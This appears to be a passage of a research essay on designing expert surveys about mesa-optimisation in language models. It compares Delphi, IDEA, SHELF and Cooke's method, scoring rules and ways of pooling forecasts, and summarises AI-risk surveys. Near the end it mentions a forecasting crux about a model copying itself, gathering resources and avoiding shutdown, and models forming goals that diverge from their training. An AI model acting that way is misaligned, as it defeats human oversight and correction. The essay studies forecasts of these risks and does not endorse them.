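When the team described the method, they had tried it only among themselves and had not worked out how to summarise the results except in a long written discussion. Standard analyses of card sorts suit simpler tasks than this one, in which people invent cards and use some of them twice. A partial solution would be to fix about fifteen core cards and count how often experts group each pair together. If nine of twelve experts put "mesa-optimiser" with "deceptive alignment" and only two put it with "in-context learning", most of them evidently understand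 the term in the divergent-objective sense. The counts would not explain why, but a list of the ways people misread each draft question would be enough to improve the survey's wording.

### A questionnaire that people answer once

In the simplest procedure, organisers test a questionnaire on a few people and then send it out. Each respondent answers once, without seeing anyone else's answers, and an analyst combines the results. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) used this procedure in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. They approached attendees at random at three AI conferences, collected 406 email addresses from those willing to take part, and received 164 complete responses.

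A one-off survey suits busy specialists because they can answer whenever they like. But someone who misreads a question never finds out, and someone who has missed an important experiment doesn't hear about it from respondents who know it. Experiments on more elaborate procedures usually compare them with averaged one-off answers, which tend to do worse.

### The Delphi method

The Delphi method adds anonymous feedback to the questionnaire. Over several rounds, a facilitator collects everyone's estimates and reasons, sends the group a summary and invites each expert to revise. The experts never communicate directly, so nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in public.

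Traditionally the rounds continue until the group reaches consensus, but consensus has no agreed definition. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a task-force report on healthcare decisions, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) found thresholds ranging from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids the problem by fixing the number of rounds and then combining the answers mathematically.

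*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the controlled studies. Delphi groups did better than averages of separate individuals in twelve studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. They had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. These counts don't show how large the gains were, and many of the experiments used simplified laboratory versions of Delphi.

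A later experiment found smaller differences. Graefe and Armstrong (2011), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, gave 227 people ten factual questions with percentages as answers. The four methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Delphi was better than ordinary meetings on two questions and equally good on the other eight. But the task did not depend on different people holding different pieces of information, which is when talking should help most. Participants preferred personal contact to communicating by computer, and liked prediction markets least. These preferences matter if organisers want the same specialists back next year.

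At least one Delphi study has surveyed specialists in AI forecasting. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used the method to set research priorities. Four facilitators invited 32 experts, and 15 answered open questions about what the field should study. The facilitators merged the answers into a list and sent it back for comment. Twelve of the 15 then rated each item for importance and feasibility. Losing three people is tolerable, but a study with five rounds could lose many more.

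Delphi's main weakness for mesa-optimisation is that its summaries convey numbers better than arguments. An expert who learns that the median answer is 20% still doesn't know whether the others have seen better evidence or understood "planning" differently.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol keeps private estimates but lets the experts talk between rounds. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe a team with four roles, some of which one person can combine: a coordinator, a facilitator, an analyst and a "problem owner", who needs the answers. The procedure has four steps:

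1. **Investigate.** After an introductory call, each expert researches the questions without talking to other members of the panel, then submits private estimates. For the probability of an event, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and their best guess, in that order. Starting with the extremes encourages people to consider evidence on both sides before they settle on a number.
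2. **Discuss.** The analyst checks apparent slips with the experts and plots everyone's answers under code names. The facilitator picks contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value higher or lower.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately submits a second set of estimates. They do not have to agree.
4. **Aggregate.** The analyst combines the second-round estimates, usually by taking a simple average.

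*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol on events on the Great Barrier Reef whose outcomes became known within months. The researchers invited 305 people, of whom 76 completed the first round and 58 the second. Of the 44 who changed any best estimates, 36 became more accurate overall. The researchers divided participants into eight groups, whose 80% intervals contained the truth about 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second. Neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted accuracy.

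Much of the benefit of discussion came from clearing up misunderstandings. When one group estimated the density of starfish on a reef, one very high answer raised the average to 10.16 per survey tow. Only three people revised their answers after the discussion, but the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14. One participant in the study explained that they had written 60 by mistake and meant 0.6. Misreadings of "planning" will be harder to spot than a misplaced decimal point, but discussion gives people a chance to notice them.

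The reef study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from asking people to think again. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, written by researchers who helped develop IDEA, reports that the protocol has produced accurate predictions of which research findings will replicate. This is some evidence from a closer task, since the draft questions on mesa-optimisation also depend on whether a second team can reproduce a result.

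IDEA seems the best fit for a few dozen busy specialists. The reef study took five weeks and needed only a conference call, email and PDF forms. Groups of five to nine were large enough, since combining the answers of all 58 people gave no better results than the average group.

### The Sheffield Elicitation Framework

In the Sheffield framework, the experts agree on an answer instead of having one calculated. A facilitator trains them with a practice problem and asks about their evidence and any vested interests. Each expert then privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles for the unknown quantity. The facilitator turns these into probability curves, shows them to the group and leads a discussion. The group then agrees on the curve that a rational, impartial observer would draw after hearing everything, and checks what it implies in practice. Imagining this observer lets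 the experts agree on an answer without giving up their own views.

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compares the Sheffield framework with equal weighting and with Cooke's method, which is described below. Three specialists in motor neurone disease answered ten questions to which the researchers knew the answers. The Sheffield answers scored best on two of three measures, and Cooke's method had the smallest squared error in its central estimates. Both did better than any of the experts alone. This is weak evidence, because there were only three experts and they had answered every question individually before they met. The Sheffield curves were narrower than the others, which could mean better knowledge or more overconfidence.

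The Sheffield framework requires all the experts to meet at the same time with an experienced facilitator, which is difficult to arrange for a few dozen people. Soares and colleagues suggest using it when there is little evidence, because experts can learn from each other. But they warn that when the purpose is to decide what research to commission, seeking consensus may understate how much experts differ. That warning should count for more here. If half a panel gives 5% and the other half gives 60%, a research funder needs to know that, and an agreed 30% would conceal it.

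### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who judge uncertainty well, as measured by seed questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. For each seed question, the expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the scale into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

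Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. The first step is to measure how far the results are from those percentages:

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

N is the number of seed questions, and the sum runs over the four bins. For each bin, s is the share of true answers that fell into it and p is the share expected if the expert is perfectly calibrated. The calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, so a higher C indicates better calibration. The analyst reads C from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

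The information score I rewards precise answers. For each seed question the analyst calculates

Σ p ln(p / r)

where r is the share of the question's whole range that the bin covers. The range includes every expert's values and the true answer, with a 10% margin at each end. I is the average over all the seed questions. An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the highest score on the same measure.

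Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions, each about the percentage of cases in which an experiment will change a model's output. For simplicity, each expert gives the same three values for every question, and the range is 0 to 100.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50% and 95% values | 10, 40, 80 | 30, 40, 50 |
| True answers in each bin | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 3, 2 |
| T | 0.89 | 10.62 |
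| Calibration score C | 0.83 | 0.014 |
| Information score I | 0.13 | 1.15 |
| C × I | 0.109 | 0.016 |
| Weight | 87% | 13% |

Expert B is almost nine times as informative as A, but half the true answers fell outside B's range of 30 to 50, when only one in ten should have. So B gets little weight, and a cut-off of 0.05 would exclude B.

With so few questions, a small change in them can change the weights a lot. If one of the true answers had been 32 instead of 28, B's calibration score would have been 0.10 and B's weight 52%. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, Cooke's method gave one of the three specialists no weight, but the same specialist would have had the largest weight, 45%, without the four seed questions that used a different scale.

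Testing experts is worthwhile. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate. It is less clear that weighting experts by their test performance, as Cooke does, is better than weighting them equally. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that early comparisons judged Cooke's method by its own formula, on the same seed questions used to set the weights.

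*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* deals with the second problem by calculating the weights from some seed questions and testing them on the rest. On the questions that set the weights, Cooke's method did better than equal weighting in 32 of 33 studies. On the others, its calibration was worse. When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, its calibration score was 75% of the score for equal weighting, but its information score was about twice as high. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much one values precision, and it is doubtful for mesa-optimisation, where overconfidence is a serious danger.

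The method is also a lot of work for busy people, and Hanea and Nane describe it as "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. In addition, the seed questions ask for quantities, whereas the main questions here ask for probabilities of events. Using the weights would therefore mean assuming that skill at estimating quantities carries over to estimating probabilities.

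### What could serve as seed questions

AI forecasting has few ready-made seed questions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field lacks resolved forecasts to measure calibration. The 2018 conference survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues included four yes-or-no calibration questions, on topics such as self-driving cars and whether OpenAI would beat a professional team at Dota 2. Four questions are too few to measure anyone's calibration, and none of them concerned what happens inside a model.

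The ideal seed question, according to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, has an answer that nobody knows when the experts respond but that becomes known afterwards. Interpretability experiments that nobody has yet published fit this description well. For example, organisers could ask:

- In what percentage of 200 couplets will replacing the activations at the line break change the rhyme in a particular open model?
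- By how many percentage points will removing the representation of "accountant" reduce the model's use of "an"?
- What percentage of the effects that one team finds will a second team reproduce?

Results that are already public would be less useful, since interpretability researchers may remember them and AI forecasting systems may have learned them in training.

Organisers should commission the experiments themselves, publish the plans in advance and commit to releasing every result. If they relied instead on results that research teams were about to publish, failed experiments would be under-represented, and respondents who expect experiments to succeed would look better calibrated than they are.

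The people who run the experiments can't answer questions about them, which is a problem in a small field because it leaves fewer experts to survey. In *Co-designing and building an expert-elicited non-parametric Bayesian network model*, a study of the spread of an oyster parasite, two international experts helped to write 15 calibration questions and so could not join the panel. Organisers could recruit doctoral students to run the experiments, to avoid losing people they want as respondents.

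Similar experiments also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If a new model is unusually easy to redirect, an expert who didn't expect this will be wrong about every experiment on it. Calleo calculates that 18 to 21 seed questions in three social-science studies were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations with related questions, the usual test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. So it would be better to ask four questions about each of four quite different models than sixteen about one.

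Even sixteen well-chosen questions would be too few to set precise weights. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements. Sixteen are enough to identify people whose ranges are far too narrow, and to show whether a whole group tends to expect too much or too little from experiments. They are also relevant mainly to the planning question. Predicting how today's models respond to interventions is a different skill from predicting whether future training will produce stable objectives that conflict with that training, and no experiment available now would test the second skill directly.

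### Rewarding honesty when the truth comes late

When an outcome becomes known soon, organisers can reward honesty with a proper scoring rule, under which people expect their best score if they state what they believe. One such rule charges a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Someone who believes an event is 30% likely and reports q expects a penalty of

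0.3 × (1 − q)² + 0.7 × q²

which is smallest when q is 0.3. But the draft questions on mesa-optimisation don't resolve until the end of 2031, and "never" can't be confirmed at all. Two methods reward people by comparing their answers with other people's instead.

**Reciprocal scoring**, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, rewards forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another group, while that group tries to predict theirs. If both groups are capable, can't coordinate and believe the other is trying to get the right answer, each person's best strategy is to work out the most defensible forecast, because the others should arrive at it too.

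The method fails when someone knows or believes something that the other group does not. A laboratory employee who has seen unpublished evidence of planning might put the probability at 60% but expect the other group's median to be 20%. The rule then rewards them for answering 20%. It also encourages people to pick the most obvious number, such as one they all read in the briefing. A survey meant partly to uncover unusual knowledge should not use this method as its main reward.

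**The Bayesian truth serum**, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks each person for their own answer and for the percentage of respondents who will give each possible answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The idea is that people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Those who believe that large models already plan will usually expect more people to agree with them than sceptics expect, so they should also expect "yes" to be surprisingly common. The score for giving answer k is

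ln(x_k / y_k) + Σ x_j ln(z_j / x_j)

where x is the actual share of respondents who give an answer, y is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and z is this respondent's own prediction. The second part, which adds up over all the possible answers, rewards accurate predictions. It is zero if they are perfect and negative otherwise.

Suppose 30% of respondents say that large models already plan, and they predict that 35% will say so. The other 70% predict 16%. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 20% for "yes" and 78% for "no". The first part of the score is therefore ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.39 for those who said yes and ln(0.70 / 0.78) = −0.11 for those who said no, so "yes" scores higher even though most respondents said no.

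This method makes honesty the best strategy only if there are many respondents, they share the same background assumptions and differ only in the evidence they have seen, and each expects the others to be honest. Experts on mesa-optimisation do not share the same assumptions, and they can also misjudge each other's views, as alignment researchers did about timing in the survey by Berg and colleagues. Anyone who knew about such a mistake could score well by choosing the answer whose popularity others underestimated, regardless of their own beliefs. The method also requires a fixed list of answers, so organisers would have to sort probabilities into bands.

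Both methods reward respondents according to how their answers compare with other people's, without checking whether the answers are true. If every respondent shares a mistaken view of what training does, both methods will reward them for repeating it. It seems better to pay a flat fee, with prizes for accuracy on the seed questions, and to tell respondents that organisers will publish a score for the main questions when those resolve. Organisers should still ask people to predict others' answers, because the predictions show how well each group understands the rest, but they should not attach much money to these predictions.

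### A practical schedule

The survey could take about five months from the first interview to the final estimates. All 200 people in the sampling plan would receive a questionnaire, and 48 of them would also take part in an IDEA discussion.

| Weeks | Step | People involved | Time for each respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Card-sorting interviews | Two interviewers and twelve researchers with contrasting views | 90 minutes, for those twelve only |
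| 5–7 | Revise the questions, test them on outsiders and publish plans for the seed experiments | Coordinator, two expert reviewers and the experimenters | None |
| 8–11 | Invitations, then an introductory call with a practice question | Coordinator, facilitators and all respondents | 1 hour |
| 12–14 | First round | All respondents | 2 hours |
| 15 | Check for slips and prepare charts | Analyst | A few minutes |
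| 16–17 | Written discussion under code names | Facilitators and 48 respondents | 90 minutes |
| 18–19 | Second round | 96 respondents | 45 minutes |
| 20–21 | Respondents check their final answers, and organisers publish the estimates | Coordinator and analyst | 15 minutes |
| By 30 | Release the seed results, score them and pay prizes | Experimenters and analyst | None |

The first round would contain nineteen questions, sixteen seed questions and the three main ones, close to the limit of 15 to 20 that Hemming and colleagues recommend for one day. For each main question, respondents would give the six probabilities described earlier, from "already" to "never". Asking for a lowest and highest plausible value with every probability would triple the work, so organisers should ask for these only for 2030. If the study needs an ethics committee's approval, the coordinator should apply before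 the interviews begin.

The 48 people in the discussion would be twelve interpretability researchers, twelve alignment researchers, twelve laboratory employees and twelve superforecasters, all chosen at random from those taking part. Each of the four groups would have three people from each category. If a quarter dropped out, as in the reef study, nine would remain in each group. A written discussion suits people in different time zones, and code names give laboratory staff some protection.

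Another 48 people, chosen in the same way, would revise their answers without discussion or feedback, providing the control group that the reef study lacked. Both groups should also revise their answers to the seed questions, so that organisers can see whether discussion made the answers more accurate or only more similar. The experimenters must therefore keep their results secret until the second round closes.

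If time or money runs short, organisers should drop the seed questions first, because they take up most of the first round and give only a rough idea of which experts are reliable. The card-sorting interviews are cheap and should stay, because neither discussion nor scoring can fully make up for experts interpreting the same question differently.

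## Combining answers and explaining disagreement

Suppose that organisers ignored the advice on wording and asked six experts how likely it is that mesa-optimisation will appear in large models by 2030, and that the experts answered 95%, 90%, 50%, 40%, 5% and 2%. Several formulas can combine these answers into one number. Each suits a different assumption about what the experts know and how much of that knowledge they share, but none of them can correct for experts understanding the question in different ways.

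### Four formulas

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the answers divided by six, which is 47%. The median is the middle answer, or the point halfway between the middle two if the number of answers is even. Here it is 45%.

The geometric mean of odds works on odds instead of probabilities. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 90% corresponds to odds of 9. The six answers have odds of 19, 9, 1, 0.667, 0.053 and 0.020. Multiplying them gives 0.122, the sixth root of that is 0.705, and odds of 0.705 correspond to a probability of 41%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result:

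ln(p / (1 − p)) = (1/m) × Σ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

Here m is the number of experts, pᵢ is each expert's answer and p is the pooled forecast.

Extremising moves a pooled forecast further from 50%. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power d greater than 1. With d = 2, odds of 0.705 become 0.497, and the forecast falls from 41% to 33%.

### How much evidence the experts share

A coin example in Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), shows when extremising makes sense. The coin's bias is unknown, and every bias is equally likely. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, and each concludes that the next flip has a two-thirds chance of heads. If they saw the same flip, two-thirds is also the right pooled answer. If they saw two different flips, the right answer is three-quarters. Both the mean and the geometric mean of odds give two-thirds in either case, which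 is too close to one-half when the experts have separate evidence.

Log odds measure the strength of evidence, so averaging them gives the forecast of an imaginary expert with evidence of average strength. If each expert has independent evidence, it is better to add up how far each expert's log odds have moved from their starting point. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) describes a continuous range between these cases, from averaging for people who work closely together to something closer to a vote for people who have studied entirely different sources.

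Researchers on mesa-optimisation mostly know the same few experiments. The survey would also give many of them the same briefing and have some of them take part in a discussion, so their evidence would overlap more by the second round. This overlap is a reason to extremise their combined answer little or not at all. Laboratory staff with unpublished results are the main exception, but nobody outside the laboratories can tell how much separate evidence they have.

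Extremising also needs a starting point, and 50% is often the wrong one. Neyman's more general formula moves the forecast away from the prior, the probability that the experts would have given before seeing their evidence:

new log odds = prior log odds + d × (pooled log odds − prior log odds)

If the pooled forecast for the planning question is 20% and d = 2, extremising lowers the forecast to 6% with a prior of 50%, but raises it to 54% with a prior of 5%. Experts on mesa-optimisation have no agreed prior, so an analyst could get almost any answer by choosing the prior. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) adds that the opposite correction is sometimes right. The choice depends on the balance between the prior, each expert's private information, and information that all the experts share but the decision-maker lacks.

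The arithmetic mean is exactly right, however, when one expert is correct and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay that argues against the geometric mean, considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and can't tell whom to trust. If each is equally likely to be right, the probability is half of 10% plus half of 1%, or 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

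These formulas differ most when some answers are close to 0% or 100%, as they may be for the divergent-objective question. If one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, the mean is about 5%, and it hardly changes if the second expert says 0.01% instead. The geometric mean falls from 1.0% to 0.3%. This sensitivity is useful if the second expert has strong evidence, but it is a flaw if they chose a tiny number to express general scepticism.

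An answer of exactly 0% would make the geometric mean zero, so analysts replace that answer with a small positive number. If five people say 20% and one says 0%, replacing the zero with 1% gives a pooled forecast of 13%, and replacing it with 0.01% gives 6%. The median stays at 20% in both cases. The median is the safest choice when some respondents may have misread the question or mistyped, but it also ignores an outlier who is right.

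### Tests on resolved questions

Researchers can compare these formulas on questions whose answers are now known. Neyman reports that the geometric mean of odds typically does better than the arithmetic mean on real forecasts, and that extremising improves it further. In a 2014 test on geopolitical questions, Ville Satopää and colleagues got good results with a power of 2. Neyman also notes that simple averages often beat more complicated formulas, which tend to fit the quirks of the data used to design them.

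On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had an average squared error of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. All three gave more weight to recent forecasts. Without that weighting, the errors were 0.130, 0.134 and 0.138, so favouring recent forecasts reduced the error more than the choice of formula did. Extremising with a power of 2.5 barely changed the squared error and did worse on a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes.

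Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) made the broadest comparison, in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*. They used two sets of forecasts of world events and one set of predictions about whether 25 findings in social and behavioural science would replicate. Besides the standard formulas, they tried weights based on signs of good judgement, such as giving narrower ranges, listing more reasons or changing one's mind after discussion. Most methods beat both the simple mean and the median, but most also performed very similarly to each other.

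Hanea and colleagues' extremising formula shows the problem with copying such results. For the replication questions, it turned an average of 60% into 77%. They chose its strength by finding what worked best on outcomes they already knew, which nobody can do for mesa-optimisation. They hoped the same setting would suit similar questions. Of the three sets, the replication questions are the closest to asking whether a second team will reproduce an experiment, but they are still very different from asking whether a language model plans.

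Weighting answers by confidence would be a particularly bad idea. In the replication data, people whose answers were closer to 0% or 100% tended to be more accurate, so one of the methods gave such answers more weight. In the invented example with six experts, that method would favour the answers of 95% and 2%, which may both be sensible answers to different questions. Weights based on seed questions, as in Cooke's method, would not correct for experts answering different questions either.

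There is better evidence for pooling answers than for any particular formula. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong…?* describes a 2022 tournament on existential risks in which the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation on the 38 questions resolved so far. For a single probability, the geometric mean of odds without extremising is a reasonable default, with the median beside it as a check. When every answer lies between 10% and 90%, this mean usually differs from the arithmetic mean of the probabilities by no more than three percentage points.

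### Dates and "never"

A forecast of timing is a whole curve, and the simplest way to combine curves is to average them at each date. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that expert i gives to mesa-optimisation having appeared by year t, the pooled curve is

F(t) = Σ wᵢ × Fᵢ(t)

where the weights w add up to one. Statisticians call this a linear pool. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* used one to combine experts' forecasts, with equal weights. "Never" needs no special formula, because it is one more possible outcome whose probability the analyst averages like the others. Here are three invented answers to the planning question:

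| | Already | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2050 | After 2050 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 60% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Expert B | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Expert C | 0% | 4% | 9% | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| Average | 23% | 38% | 48% | 58% | 5% | 37% |

The pooled curve levels off at 63% and never reaches 100%. It passes 50% in about 2038.

Averaging the years in which experts' probabilities reach 50%, instead of averaging the probabilities themselves, is unreliable when an expert answers "never". Suppose expert A's probability reaches 50% in 2026, B's in 2035 and C's never. Leaving C out gives an average between 2030 and 2031, but this makes the forecast earlier by excluding the most sceptical person. Entering C's answer as 2100 gives an average of about 2054, and entering it as 2200 gives a later one still. The median is 2035 with either entry, because it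 only requires "never" to count as later than the other answers.

Readers may also want to know when mesa-optimisation will appear if it appears at all. Dividing the pooled probability for 2035 by the pooled probability that it ever appears gives 48 / 63, or 76%. Doing the division for each expert first and then averaging the results gives 67%. The first method is better because it gives little weight to C's view about the timing of something C thinks will probably never happen.

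The geometric mean of odds is awkward for dates because the combined probabilities may not add up to 100%. Applied separately to "by 2050", "after 2050" and "never", it gives 61%, 0% and 32%, a total of 93%. An analyst could rescale these figures, but the results would then depend on how the form divided up the years. The arithmetic mean avoids this problem, so it is the better choice for timing curves, even though it did slightly worse on the Metaculus questions.

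### Six answers to three questions

The six experts gave forecasts of 95%, 90%, 50%, 40%, 5% and 2%, which pooled to 47%, 45% or 41%, depending on the method. But the experts may have used "mesa-optimisation" in different senses. If the first two meant the in-context-learning sense, the next two the planning sense, and the last two the divergent-objective sense, then the averages for the three senses are 92.5%, 45% and 3.5%. The two forecasts for each sense are close, so almost all of the apparent disagreement would come from the experts' different definitions.

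None of the pooled figures is an estimate for any one of the three questions. The median matches the planning pair's average only because that pair is in the middle. If two more people used the divergent-objective sense and also answered 5% and 2%, the overall mean would fall from 47% to 36%, even though nobody had learned anything about models or changed their mind.

Organisers can't tell from the spread of answers whether respondents understood the question differently, so they have to ask them what they took it to mean. Six people who all understood it in the planning sense could also give answers anywhere from 2% to 95%, because they disagreed about the evidence or about how training works.

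### Sorting a disagreement

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates on AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Forecasts of mesa-optimisation involve premises much like the first three, about what the question means, what researchers have found, and what kinds of models training tends to produce. Moral premises matter less, since values don't determine whether a model plans. A forecast of timing also depends on how fast AI will advance.

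In the discussion stage of the survey, a facilitator could take two experts with very different answers and ask each of them these questions in order, stopping if the gap closes:

| Possible source | Follow-up question | What points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "Your colleague takes the question to mean this. What would you answer if it did?" | The answers agree once both experts use the same meaning |
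| Evidence | "Which findings affected your answer most? Read your colleague's list and answer again." | The gap shrinks after they exchange lists |
| Background theory | "Suppose a developer trains a model with a thousand times today's computing on tasks that reward planning months ahead. How likely is it to compare plans in its activations?" | The answers differ even though both experts know the same findings |
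| Speed of progress | "How likely is it that a developer will train such a model by 2035?" | The experts agree about what the model would do but not about when it will exist |

Meaning has to come first, because the later answers can't be compared if the experts are talking about different things. Evidence comes before theory, since two experts may disagree about what training produces only because one of them hasn't heard of the Sokoban network. If they know the same experiments and still disagree, they probably differ over a general view, such as Hobbhahn and Peigné's claim that a transformer has no good place to put a single search algorithm.

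The last two questions separate disagreements that a single forecast would combine. Suppose expert A gives a 90% chance that a developer will train such a model by 2035 and a 60% chance that it would plan internally. Leaving aside other ways in which planning might appear, A's forecast for 2035 is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. B gives 30% and 60%, and C gives 90% and 20%, so both forecasts are 18%. B disagrees with A only about the speed of progress, while C disagrees with A only about theory. B and C appear to agree, but if a developer announced such a model next year, B's forecast would rise to 60% and C's only to 20%.

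The procedure has limits. People may adjust their later answers to justify their first number. An expert may also have a general sense that change is slow, which affects the last two answers but isn't recorded separately. It helps to collect the answers privately before the two experts talk, and to also ask a few people who agree with each other, because their agreement may be accidental.

### An older example from AI safety

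A 2021 survey of AI safety researchers shows how much answers can vary even within one small field. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation known for its pessimism about advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, most of them at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and a few similar organisations. He received 44 replies.

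In the first question, respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The mean answer was about 30% and the median 20%. In the second, they estimated how likely such a loss was because AI systems failed to do what the people deploying them intended. The mean was about 40% and the median 30%, and individual answers included 2% and 96%.

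Respondents' comments show that some of this spread came from interpreting the questions differently. One person who answered 50% to the second question said a narrower reading would lower the figure to about 15%. Another answered 56%, but would have said 38% if the question were taken literally. A third found "drastically less" confusing, because it could describe a future that was good but could have been much better.

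The averages also depended heavily on who replied. On the second question, MIRI staff gave a mean of 80% and people at other named organisations gave 28%. Five of the 27 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, so the mean for those 27 was about 37%. In a separate 2020 survey of similar researchers, only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. With that proportion of MIRI staff, the same group averages would have given an overall mean of 29%.

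The 2020 survey asked about existential catastrophe due to AI, which covers misuse as well as accidents and so should have produced higher answers. The answers were lower, with a mean of 23% and a median of 10%. The smaller share of MIRI staff may be part of the reason. The answer form may also have contributed, since it listed fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers look more normal. Neither survey asked follow-up questions that could separate these explanations.

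### When opponents look for cruxes together

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagree about AI risk through adversarial collaboration, in which each side has to describe the other's view fairly and the two work together, agreeing in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the participants read, forecast, debated online and talked in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

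Their views hardly converged. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously that spring, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

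Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments well. Events expected by 2030 did not explain much of it either. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and all participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them, estimating how likely each was to happen and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. The organisers then worked out how much, on average, learning whether each one happened would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant.

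One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The sceptics would become more worried if a group found this, and the concerned group would become less worried if none did.

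Arithmetic partly explains such small effects. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect a greater than 10% chance of later raising that to 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The same limit would apply to experts who answer the divergent-objective question with a tiny probability. Answers to the planning question can change more, because someone at 40% can move a long way in either direction.

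The two groups also had different cruxes. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment and progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that real demonstrations would change their views. If experts on mesa-optimisation divide in the same way, a convincing experiment on a large model would persuade sceptics more than another argument about what training favours.

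Some of the remaining disagreement was about speed. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The groups gave similar probabilities to a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. Other differences were more theoretical. For example, the groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, a question close to mesa-optimisation in the divergent-objective sense.

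Rosenberg and colleagues also suspect that the two groups imagined different events when they read the same crux. A concerned participant who read that an AI had resisted being shut down might picture it defying a government, while a sceptic might picture something harmless that technically met the criteria. Some of the apparent disagreement about theory may therefore have been disagreement about what the cruxes meant.

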